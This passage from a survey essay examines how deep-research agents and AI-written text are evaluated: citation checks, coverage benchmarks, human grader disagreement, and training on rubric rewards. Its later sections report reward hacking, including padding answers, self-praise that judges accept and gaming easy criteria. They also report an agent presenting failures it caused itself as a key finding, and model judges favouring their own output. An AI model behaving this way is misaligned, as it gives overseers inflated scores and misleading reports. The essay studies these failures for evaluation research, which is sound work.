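Perplexity falls from first place to last. The tasks differ and the products may have changed, but a likely cause is that Wiki Live Challenge's extraction model assigns any statement without its own citation the next one in the text. When eight sentences precede a single citation, the checker tests all eight against that page. Earlier checkers typically test only sentences with explicit citations, according to Han and colleagues. Wang and colleagues instead think Perplexity scored low because it cites only some of the material it retrieves.

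The stricter rule has a good precedent in Wikipedia, which requires a citation by the end of the paragraph for anything a reader could reasonably challenge. But the stricter rule groups citing the wrong page with citing no page, and a developer would fix these two faults differently.

Onweller and colleagues also treat a citation as covering the uncited sentences before it. They found that the share of supported claims fell as agents did more research. Raising the limit on tool calls (such as searches) from 2 to 150 lowered it from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. If more research also led to longer passages between citations, their rule for matching citations to sentences would account for some of the fall.

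### Tracing uncited sentences to earlier sources

DEER handles uncited sentences more carefully in its separate check on the use of sources. In its reports, only 62.5% of the claims that a source could verify have their own citation. Han and colleagues therefore have a model sort claims into six types. Type A has its own citation. Types B and C depend on a source cited elsewhere, in the same section or an earlier one. Type D repeats something from the report, type E needs no source, and type F needs one but has none.

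For types B and C, the model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citation. Suppose a report cites a source for solar cells that exceed 45% efficiency in the laboratory. The next sentence attributes this efficiency to layers of different semiconductors, so the checker tests it against the same source. A later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane is type F because it doesn't depend on any earlier sentence.

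With this method, the checker can test about 91% of verifiable claims. For 131 uncited claims that the model had classified correctly, 71% of the citations it borrowed matched ones that experts had linked to the same claim. Collecting every citation in the surrounding sentences found up to 93% of the right ones but added many irrelevant ones. A wrong link can make a well-sourced claim fail, but it can make a claim pass only if the borrowed source happens to support it.

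Two people reviewed 100 claims and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. The checker chosen for the final step matched 77% of their verdicts, and always answering "supported" would have matched more. It did better, at 88.5%, on a test with claims that the researchers had made false by negating them or changing a number. The checker therefore seems good at catching false claims but too quick to reject sound ones, so DEER's factuality scores are probably too low.

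One reason may be that, to save money, it reads only the two most relevant passages of each source. When it read whole documents, its F1 score rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but the cost rose from $0.95 to $3.46 per thousand claims.

Type F claims don't count towards factuality, so an agent that invents a fact without citing anything lowers a different score, the share of claims that have evidence. Another benchmark, ReportBench, does check uncited statements against the web, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

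DEER's results also show that a judge that only reads the text could be badly wrong. GPT-5.2 without web search had the best score on four of the five quality dimensions, but scored only 2.11 out of 10 for information integrity. OpenAI's deep research agent scored lower than GPT-5.2 on all five dimensions, but got 6.97 for integrity.

### Coverage measured on a tree of knowledge

DRBench Pro (October 2026) tests coverage against many linked Wikipedia articles instead of one. Huang and colleagues chose two starting articles in each of 24 domains, such as the Cray-1 supercomputer and the Treaty of Waitangi. A program followed links up to three steps from each starting article, and Claude Opus 4.8 kept up to 50 links from the starting article and five from each later one. Each of the 144 tasks uses ten links from a starting article and all the articles reached through them. The agent receives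 only a general research question.

Every link becomes a criterion, which asks whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. This produced 44,102 criteria. About 80% of them concern the third step, so a plain share of criteria met would mostly measure remote details. Huang and colleagues instead calculate two scores from the outer links inward:

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4m

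depth = 0.25x + 0.75d(0.75 + 0.25x)

Here x is 1 if the report covers a link and 0 if it doesn't, m is the average breadth of the links directly beyond it, and d is their average depth, weighted toward the best-covered one. For a link with nothing beyond it, both scores equal x. A report that covers a link but nothing beyond it gets 0.6 for breadth and 0.25 for depth. A report that misses the link but covers everything beyond it gets 0.4 for breadth and 0.56 for depth. The overall score for a task is the square root of breadth times depth, so a low score on either one lowers it.

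Claude Opus 5 came first of 16 agents with 57.04%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 50.98%. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored 46.06%, although its reports averaged 9,000 words and Grok's about 1,700. Three experts graded 72 reports, and their overall grades had an average Spearman correlation within each task of 0.83 with these scores and 0.60 with the plain share of criteria met.

The percentages depend heavily on which model builds the tree. When Huang and colleagues had a different model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten tasks from the same starting articles, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. A Claude model had built the original trees, so some of the original lead may come from Claude models tending to treat the same links as important.

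A report can lack material that the model found during its research. In tests of seven models, the final reports did not fully meet 47% of the criteria that the retrieved material had fully met. Some of those omissions were presumably mistakes, but writing well also involves leaving things out. Qwen3.8 Max's score fell from 49.1% to 43.3% when the researchers asked for 1,200 words instead of its usual 2,250, yet a user who wanted a short briefing might have preferred the shorter version.

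### Pages that won't open and agents that read the answers

A checker that can't open a page can't determine whether it is behind a paywall, temporarily unavailable or invented. In another case from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an agent gave the correct price for a corporate takeover but cited a page that apparently never existed. The researchers found no trace of it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

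Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 70 support their claims, 15 do not, 10 lead to paywalled pages and 5 have invented web addresses. Counting every page that can't be opened as a failure gives an accuracy of 70%, which is too low if any of the paywalled pages support their claims. Leaving those pages out gives 70/85, or 82%, which is too high, because accuracy would be only 80% even if every paywalled page supported its claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that citation checks overestimate reliability if 3–13% of the web addresses are invented. This is true of checks that leave out unopened pages, but not of checks that count them as failures.

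DEER avoids both errors by reporting unopened pages separately. *CompareDR* (2026) goes further and asks its checker to judge separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. The takeover price would fail the first test and could pass the second. *CompareDR* also instructs the checker not to count a failure to fetch a page as a contradiction.

Some reports can't be checked at all. Tongyi and Deep Researcher often left out properly formatted citation markers, so Wiki Live Challenge gives no reference accuracy score for them. It also has no figure for how often they used the forbidden Wikipedia article.

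Wang and colleagues removed the statements that cited the article before measuring coverage, but this misses agents that use the article without citing it. An agent could open the Wikipedia article, follow its footnotes and cite those sources instead, and every fact it found that way would count as its own research. A third of Perplexity's statements cited the article, and it still had the second-highest coverage after they were removed. It may be good at finding facts, but it may also have used the article in ways the filter missed. Blocking the article in the search tool, as *DeepResearch Bench II* recommends for its own sources, would be more reliable where the tester controls the tool.

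DRBench Pro has a milder version of this problem. Its criteria come from Wikipedia, and Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% in a setup that searches only Wikipedia but 36.5% with its own web search. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two setups organise research, but searching the source of the criteria probably helped. Restricting the search to Wikipedia isn't essential, though. On 24 of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.4% in the Wikipedia setup, with about 10 searches per report, and 57.1% on the open web, with about 134.

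## What expert reviewers value and how far rubric scores follow them

The quality of a whole text is harder to settle than whether a cited page supports a sentence. The citation question has a right answer, even if a checker gets it wrong, but experienced readers value different things in a text. Their disagreement limits how closely any rubric can follow them and makes the choice of reviewers almost as important as the choice of criteria.

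### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers set no common standard because they wanted to see how people grade when nobody tells them what to reward.

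Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and every paper received at least five. With 53 readers, a few eccentric ones can produce most of that spread, so these figures make the disagreement look worse than it was. The median correlation between two readers, only 0.31, is more informative.

If every pair of readers had a correlation of 0.31, the average grade from k readers would have a reliability of

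0.31k / (1 + 0.31(k − 1)),

where reliability is the correlation to expect with the average from another k readers of the same kind. Two readers would reach 0.47, and it would take nine to reach 0.80. A judge that perfectly reproduced the average of a very large panel would still have a correlation of only about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31) with any one member. So if an LLM judge's grades correlate at 0.5 with one person's, the judge may be mediocre or it may be close to the best possible.

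More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest included substantial agreement about which papers were better. To explain the remaining differences, the researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found five "schools of thought", each of which cared most about a different quality: ideas, organisation, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), wording, or what the researchers called flavour (style and personal interest).

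Setting the weights in a rubric therefore favors some of these schools over others, whether or not that is intended. Wiki Live Challenge gives 28% of its score to "words to watch", which would please readers who care about wording more than it would please those who care about ideas. Averaging over a mixed panel avoids favoring one school, but the resulting grade may not match any school's opinion of a text.

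Experts in the same field didn't share a standard. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, perhaps because the teachers graded more consistently or were closer to the standards all the readers had in common. Eleven years earlier, Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays. The three schools of thought they identified were so weak that they could have been due to chance. A panel drawn from one profession can therefore look more unanimous than the texts' eventual readers.

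### Sixteen criteria for Korean essays

A rubric should reduce such disagreement by telling readers what to reward. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined the scores that people gave using a detailed rubric. No LLM judge took part, so a model's grading errors can't explain the results.

Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. School students wrote six of the essays, and four older language models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each. Each set of six had two essays at elementary, two at middle and two at high school level, and the models were prompted to write at those levels.

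| Criterion (maximum) | Students | Language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction (10) | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria (35) | 21.84 | 30.34 | +8.53 |
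| Avoiding repeated words (5) | 4.22 | 4.17 | −0.06 |
| Creative wording or style (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Total (100) | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

The models scored 18.35 points higher than the students on average, and each of the four models had a higher average than the students. Spelling and register account for 8.19 points of that gap (44.7%), although they carry only 15 of the 100 available points. An essay earned all 10 points for spelling if errors made up less than 1% of its words, 5 points if they made up no more than 3%, and none above that. The models' essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70.

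The models gained 23.39 points on twelve criteria and lost 5.04 on the other four, so spelling and register account for 44.7% of the net gap but 35% of the points gained. That is still a large share for two criteria on which most of the models' essays had no room to differ.

Students' essays had the highest average of any source for creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with Qwen2's for creative wording. The printed scale for creative content has only two scores, 0 and 10. Students' essays received 8 favourable ratings out of 18 on that criterion, and Qwen2's received the equivalent of 5, a difference of only three ratings.

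### How a correct total can mislead

The models' essays earned more points under this rubric, 72 to 53, and all three readers gave the students the lowest total score. These totals can't establish that the models' essays were better in most ways that matter to a reader, though somebody who saw only the totals would probably conclude that they were.

Expression carries half of the points, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers adapted. If expression had its official share and the rest were divided between content and organisation in their present proportions, the models would still lead the students by about 19 points. The expression section contains the two criteria that helped the models most, but also three of the four that helped the students.

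Without the spelling and register criteria, the models would still lead by 10.16 points out of 85. Reversing the result by giving the two creativity criteria more weight would require raising them from 20% of the total to about 59%. The direction of the result is therefore fairly robust. The size of the lead is much less informative, because it combines students' misspellings, which software could correct in a minute, with thin evidence, which it probably couldn't correct without changing the argument.

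The breakdown by school level reveals a different problem.

| Level | Students | Language models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 42.50 | 67.25 | 24.75 |
| Middle | 53.83 | 75.50 | 21.67 |
| High | 64.00 | 72.63 | 8.63 |

Models prompted to write at an elementary level scored higher than the real high-school students. If the assignment was to write as a child of that age would, scoring 25 points above the children suggests they failed, but the rubric has no criterion for sounding the right age. There were only two student essays at each level, so the exact gaps mean little, but the example shows that an essay can score well without meeting part of its assignment.

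The ten easy points for spelling don't change the order of the four models, but they matter when the comparison includes a person. This is one reason to be careful with claims that a system writes better than people.

### Where the readers disagreed

The intraclass correlation for the average of the three readers was 0.82 for the total score, 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative wording and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The 95% intervals for the last three include zero. On natural phrasing, one reader scored every model above the students, another scored every model below them, and the third gave the students and GPT-4o the same average and scored the other models lower.

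Removing criteria on which people disagree, such as the two for creativity here, would make the rubric more consistent but narrow its idea of good writing. Removing those two would also widen the models' lead over the students from 18.35 to 22.16 points, because the students did relatively well on them. Readers who value originality wouldn't consider the narrower rubric an improvement, even if they disagree about which essays are original.

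The low agreement among readers also limits how closely an LLM judge's scores could match theirs. By the same square-root rule as before, a judge that captured everything the three readers had in common could reach a correlation of about 0.91 with their average total, but only about 0.48 with their average score for natural phrasing. A judge that agrees poorly with people on a subjective criterion is therefore not necessarily at fault.

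Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *R2-Write*, which trains models to revise what they write. They treat aesthetic judgements and cultural preferences as having no right answer, and repetition, factual errors and departures from the request as faults that an LLM judge can find. This distinction is sensible for revision. In grading, however, a score may cover those faults well and aesthetic and cultural qualities hardly at all, while readers take it as a measure of both.

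Even the agreement on totals needs careful interpretation, because the intraclass correlation rises when texts differ widely, and the large difference between students and models helped to spread these essays out. The readers disagreed on the order of the four models. Two put Qwen2 first and one put GPT-4o first, so agreement would probably be lower on essays written only by models.

### Readers who had helped to build the rubric

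The scoring was not fully blind. The readers had first guessed whether a student or a model wrote each of 30 other essays. After learning the answers, they discussed the recurring features and built the rubric from these observations. When they scored the 30 essays described above, they weren't told who had written them, but they recorded a guess for each one while scoring.

This may have led the readers to choose criteria that separate students' essays from models' essays, instead of good essays from bad ones. Natural phrasing, which penalises Korean that sounds translated, might be such a criterion. A reader who suspected that a model had written an essay might also have been less willing to call its content creative.

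The second problem would affect spelling much less, because the rubric ties that score to a count of errors. The models' advantage on spelling is therefore reliable, though not very interesting. The students' advantage on creativity is doubtful, because the readers disagreed about it and their guesses might have influenced it.

Park and Han acknowledge that their results can't separate the quality of a text from the readers' guesses about its source. A repeat study could have one group write the rubric and another apply it, and ask about the source only after all the scores are in. It should also use practising teachers, because undergraduates who major in the language know its conventions well but may have little experience judging what a twelve-year-old's essay should achieve.

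### Wikipedia editors and professional writers

Practising reviewers have graded generated text in several other studies. One of the earliest, *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), tested STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes a Wikipedia-like article. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles with those of a simpler system on 20 topics. The share of articles that the editors considered well organised was 25 percentage points higher for STORM, and the share they considered broad in coverage was 10 points higher.

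The editors' comments were at least as useful as their ratings. They noticed that the articles adopted the bias and tone of their internet sources and sometimes connected unrelated facts. A grader using a list of criteria can easily miss the second fault, because each fact may be true and well cited, and the article well organised, even though the system invented the connection. Wiki Live Challenge later included detailed criteria for tone, but it moved verifiability to checks of separate statements, which are a poor way to find an invented connection between two of them.

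In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) adapted the Torrance tests, a long-established psychological measure of creativity, into a checklist of 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories, covering pacing, character development, originality of theme and similar qualities. Ten experts in creative writing applied it to 48 stories, some by professional authors and the rest by language models of the time. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories.

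The researchers then had language models apply the same 14 tests to the same stories, and no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. Disagreement among the experts can't fully explain this, because they agreed moderately well. The models couldn't apply tests that the experts could, much as with the biomedical summaries that Siro and colleagues studied.

These models are now old, and so are those in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), in which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu combined five sets of preferences about writing quality into a test of 4,729 judgements. Most of the general-purpose models they tried, including some that were excellent at reasoning, did little better than guessing. A model they trained for the task was right 74% of the time. The texts therefore contained signs of quality that a model could learn to detect, but being good at reasoning wasn't enough to detect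 them.

The two studies suggest different remedies. If a judge can't apply a criterion, rewriting the criterion may not help much, but examples of expert judgements might. That fits the results on RubricBench, where criteria and weights learned from people's preferences did almost as well as lists written by people.

### Hand grading by the people who need the work

Fiction is a demanding test of taste, but most users of deep research agents want something they can use at work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on 11 tasks based on its employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

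In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded the models' work against the standards they apply to human colleagues. The score is the share of rubric items that the work meets, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, although 65% would be a respectable score on many benchmarks. The rubric items that a model meets may also be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report whose main conclusion was an artefact of the set-up could still earn many points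 on a rubric with separate items for running the experiment, analysing the data and presenting a clear conclusion.

As a rubric gets longer, a high average score becomes weaker evidence that the work is acceptable. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a system meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score would be 95%, but only 36% of its reports would meet all 20. In practice failures tend to cluster, so more reports would probably meet all 20, and some failures aren't serious enough to justify rejection. Still, a reviewer deciding whether to accept a report needs to know which requirements it failed, which the average doesn't show.

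Epoch's scores can also understate how useful models are. The staff removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average therefore covers the tasks that remained difficult, not everything an employee does.

The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that none of six models met the standard for employees. This time the hand grades clearly separated the two leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

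In October the reverse had happened: GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it in the hand grades. Doing well on easily scored benchmarks is evidently related to producing work that an employer would accept, but a lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the other. Epoch's standard is also only one organisation's, and its staff have firm views about what a clear chart looks like. A law firm or a newspaper might rank the same models differently.

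Hong also found that the models rated their own output above better work by people. This is a serious problem for LLM judges because many benchmarks ask a model to compare generated text with a human reference. When the same model writes and judges, it probably applies similar standards to both tasks, so whatever led it to produce a cluttered chart may also keep it from marking the chart down.

Newer models may still favor their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference across 20 models and could make it worse. Using a judge from another company is an obvious precaution, but it will help less if models from different companies have learned to favor similar writing. Some comparisons with human reviewers therefore remain necessary.

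### Stronger and weaker ways to validate a judge

Nearly every benchmark of long-form writing reports some agreement between its scores and people's judgments. The strength of this evidence depends on what those people saw and what they had to decide.

Blind, independent ratings of the whole text provide the strongest evidence. The reviewers don't know who wrote a text or how the judge scored it, and they use their own idea of quality instead of the benchmark's criteria. If their ratings agree with the judge's scores, that supports the entire method, including the choice of standard, the wording and the weights. The overall grades from DEER's experts are close to this design, and so are those from RACE's annotators, who had only basic guidance. But experts disagree with each other. Two of RACE's annotators preferred the same report only 68% of the time, so a study needs many texts, or several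 reviewers for each text, to distinguish a good judge from a fair one.

High agreement is easier to get when people are asked to judge the same criteria as the LLM judge, as Wiki Live Challenge did with its annotators. This is a good test of whether the judge can apply the rubric, but it doesn't test the rubric itself. If an LLM judge matched all 72 of the readers' spelling scores for the models' essays in the Korean study, that still wouldn't show whether spelling deserved ten points.

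Differences between the two designs' results can also be useful. If a judge's scores match people's on every criterion but not on overall quality, the problem is probably the choice of criteria or their weights. If they match only on overall quality, a developer shouldn't rely on the judge to identify particular faults.

Showing people the judge's verdict and reasoning, and asking whether they accept it, is weaker still. A fluent explanation draws attention to the evidence in its favour, and objecting takes more effort than agreeing. Suppose a judge is right about 75% of its yes-or-no verdicts. An independent reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, would agree with it on

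0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

of them. Now suppose that reviewers see the judge's reasoning first, accept every correct verdict and notice 40% of the mistakes. They would accept

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90.

The same judge gets 70% in one study and 90% in the other. This kind of deference could help explain the 99.3% agreement in *DR. BENCH*, where people checked the judge's own scores.

This method is still useful because it is quick, and reviewers who read the judge's reasons may discover a fault they would miss from the score alone. To measure how much reviewers defer to the judge, researchers could secretly reverse some of the verdicts and have a model write equally fluent reasons for them. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of the genuine verdicts and 60% of the reversed ones. If they never object to a correct verdict, these figures imply that they catch half of the wrong ones and that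 the judge is right 80% of the time. Both estimates would be too high if the invented reasons were less convincing, because reviewers would then reject reversed verdicts more readily than the judge's real mistakes.

One group of reviewers could do all three jobs if they did them in the right order. They would first grade the whole text and say whether they would accept it as finished work. Only then would they see the criteria and give their own verdicts, and they would read the judge's reasoning last. The first step takes the longest, so the other two would add fairly little time.

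## What happens when models are trained to score well on a rubric

Benchmarks use rubrics to compare existing texts, but developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training. A rubric that agrees with human reviewers on existing reports may still be a bad one to train on. Suppose that reports naming specific competitors are usually better than reports that don't, because their writers did more research. A criterion about naming competitors would rank existing reports well. But a model rewarded for meeting that criterion can learn to insert a few names without doing the research, and the criterion then stops indicating quality.

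*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early account of training models against rubrics. Strong models wrote the criteria with access to reference answers, and these criteria matched human preferences better than ones written without reference answers. Training also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy a judge.

### From a score to an update

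Training repeats four steps. The model writes several answers to the same request, typically 4 to 16. An LLM judge checks each answer against each criterion. A program combines the verdicts on each answer into one reward, usually a weighted average. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

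advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four answers earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 would give the same advantages, so a trivial difference between answers can affect an update as strongly as an important one. A criterion that every answer meets, or every answer fails, doesn't affect how the answers rank.

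Training therefore encourages models to meet the easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as many points as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, though the reminder is much easier to produce.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share in medicine rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion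 or that implied what it should have stated.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a 7-point scale without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so length bias probably doesn't explain why the panel preferred the untrained model's shorter answers, although it did have to grade conciseness.

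The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted material. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models that add filler to satisfy criteria about completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues used criteria generated by an automated pipeline, but physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, and 76.1% of the weight there also rewards including something.

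*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the verdicts. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

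The researchers then changed the scoring without changing the wording of the criteria.

| Training reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria are met | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 |

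The objection that a sum lets small virtues offset a serious fault evidently applies to training too. But neither alternative to summing recovered even half of the loss, so how the verdicts are combined is only part of the problem.

Writing tasks gave the opposite result. Two model judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained with a weighted sum to the untrained one, and the researchers can't yet explain why. The medical findings may therefore not carry over to essays and reports. Training on a rubric also doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric*, training on experts' criteria for following complex instructions raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795 and made answers 33% shorter.

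### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric can't cover everything a model will try. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge accepted this praise as true. In another example, the user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that meets this criterion gets full marks whether it adds a useful point about the test or an irrelevant fact about solubility.

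The method writes new criteria during training. For each request, it pairs answers from the current model with answers from an earlier one, either the original model or the version from the previous training step. Another model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the existing criteria don't cover, including signs that an answer is gaming the rubric, and turns them into weighted criteria. After duplicates are removed, eight pairs yield about eight new criteria, which supplement the human-written list.

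The table shows results on AlpacaEval, where a model judge chooses between the tested model's answer and another model's. The last column adjusts for differences in length.

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall grade from a judge | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Fixed criteria written by o3-mini | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% |
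| Human criteria plus new ones, from comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human criteria plus new ones, from comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria added about 8 points to the win rate. But the length-adjusted figures suggest that most of the improvement over the untrained model came from longer answers. Fixed human criteria raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points but did not raise the adjusted rate, and their advantage over o3-mini's criteria also disappears after the adjustment. With the new criteria, 2 to 3 points of improvement remain in the adjusted rate.

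GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so padding can't raise a model's score. A model trained on experts' science criteria scored 36.2%, and adding new criteria raised this to 38.1% at best. That is about four more correct answers out of 198, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

The new criteria can also encourage padding. One user wanted an economical way to synthesise a chemical, along with a list of the hazards. One of the criteria the method produced required a concise answer, but others required monitoring procedures, purification and advice on scaling up production, none of which the user had mentioned.

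### Learning criteria from readers' choices

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* gives people a larger role. For each of 5,651 requests, at least three of 16 experts compared two reports, and the majority decided which was better. The researchers then trained a model to write a list of criteria for each request, and a judge used the list to score both reports. The model received a reward of +1 if the experts' choice scored higher and −1 otherwise. It also gained points when another model rated the list as well designed, and lost a point if the list was badly formatted.

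The researchers tested the lists on requests they had held back, then used each kind of list to train the same deep research agent.

| Source of the criteria | Agreement with experts' choices | Agent's RACE score after training |
|---|---|---|
| People, one general list | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, for each request | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Preference-trained model, for each request | 65.7% | 49.3 |

Before training, the agent scored 41.8. Grades based on the general human list matched the experts' choices no more often than chance, perhaps because the experts saw only the two best reports on each request, and both probably met general requirements. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time when it graded each report without criteria, and hardly more often when it used its own criteria. Training on the experts' choices accounts for most of the trained model's lead. Its agreement was 64.8% when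 it was trained without the points for good design, and 61.5% when it was trained without the experts' choices.

Two experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, and the researchers treat this as a practical upper limit on a judge's accuracy. They conclude that ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining errors. But the test compares the judge with the experts' majority choice. If the experts' disagreements came from independent mistakes, a perfect judge would match that choice about 92% of the time. The limit would be near 72% only if every disagreement came from a pair on which the experts were effectively choosing at random.

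The agent's 7.5-point improvement is much larger than the gains from the other two lists. But RACE's criteria are also written by a model, and training on one model's criteria might make an agent better at satisfying another's. That can't easily explain the whole result, because training on GPT-5's criteria should have had the same effect, and it added only 1.6 points. Still, the experts compared only the reports used to train and test the criteria writer, not the trained agents' reports, so we don't know whether readers would notice the improvement.

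### Researching criteria before writing them

Doing some of the research before writing the rubric is one answer to Meituan's objection that nobody can fully specify the evidence before an investigation begins. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) use an agent to do this research. The agent collects facts, requirements and likely mistakes in up to ten rounds of searching, and a model then turns them into yes-or-no criteria. For a question about whether artificial turf can damage the lungs, GPT-5's list covers how much air a player breathes in a two-hour session.

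Mei and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tasks, using criteria from a different source each time. On DeepResearch Bench, the model scored 39.4 before this training, 42.6 with the criteria that came with the tasks, 43.0 with GPT-5's criteria and 41.5 with Gemini's. GPT-5 and Gemini both did research before writing their criteria, and the results were about as good as with the existing criteria. Because neither model also wrote criteria without research, the comparison doesn't show how much the research helped.

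They also let the model research and write its own criteria, train on them, and repeat the process. After three rounds, the small model's score on DeepResearch Bench was almost unchanged at 39.5, although it had improved on multiple-choice tests. When they deliberately ran more rounds with a 30-billion-parameter model, its average on three research benchmarks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. Each round trained the model on rewards that were already distorted, and that model then wrote the criteria for the next round.

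A warning sign before the collapse was a rise in the share of rewards at or very near 0 or 1, from 5.4% in the second round to 19.5% in the third. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Mei and colleagues suggest stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its value in the previous round.

### Fixed and changing lists

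A fixed public list is easy to inspect, but a model in training can learn to satisfy it superficially. For example, a model can delete "legendary" and "some people say", which are among Wikipedia's "words to watch", without finding better evidence. Many of Wikipedia's criteria are prohibitions, so training on them might produce short, bland articles instead of padded ones. This is a guess, since none of these studies trained a model on that list.

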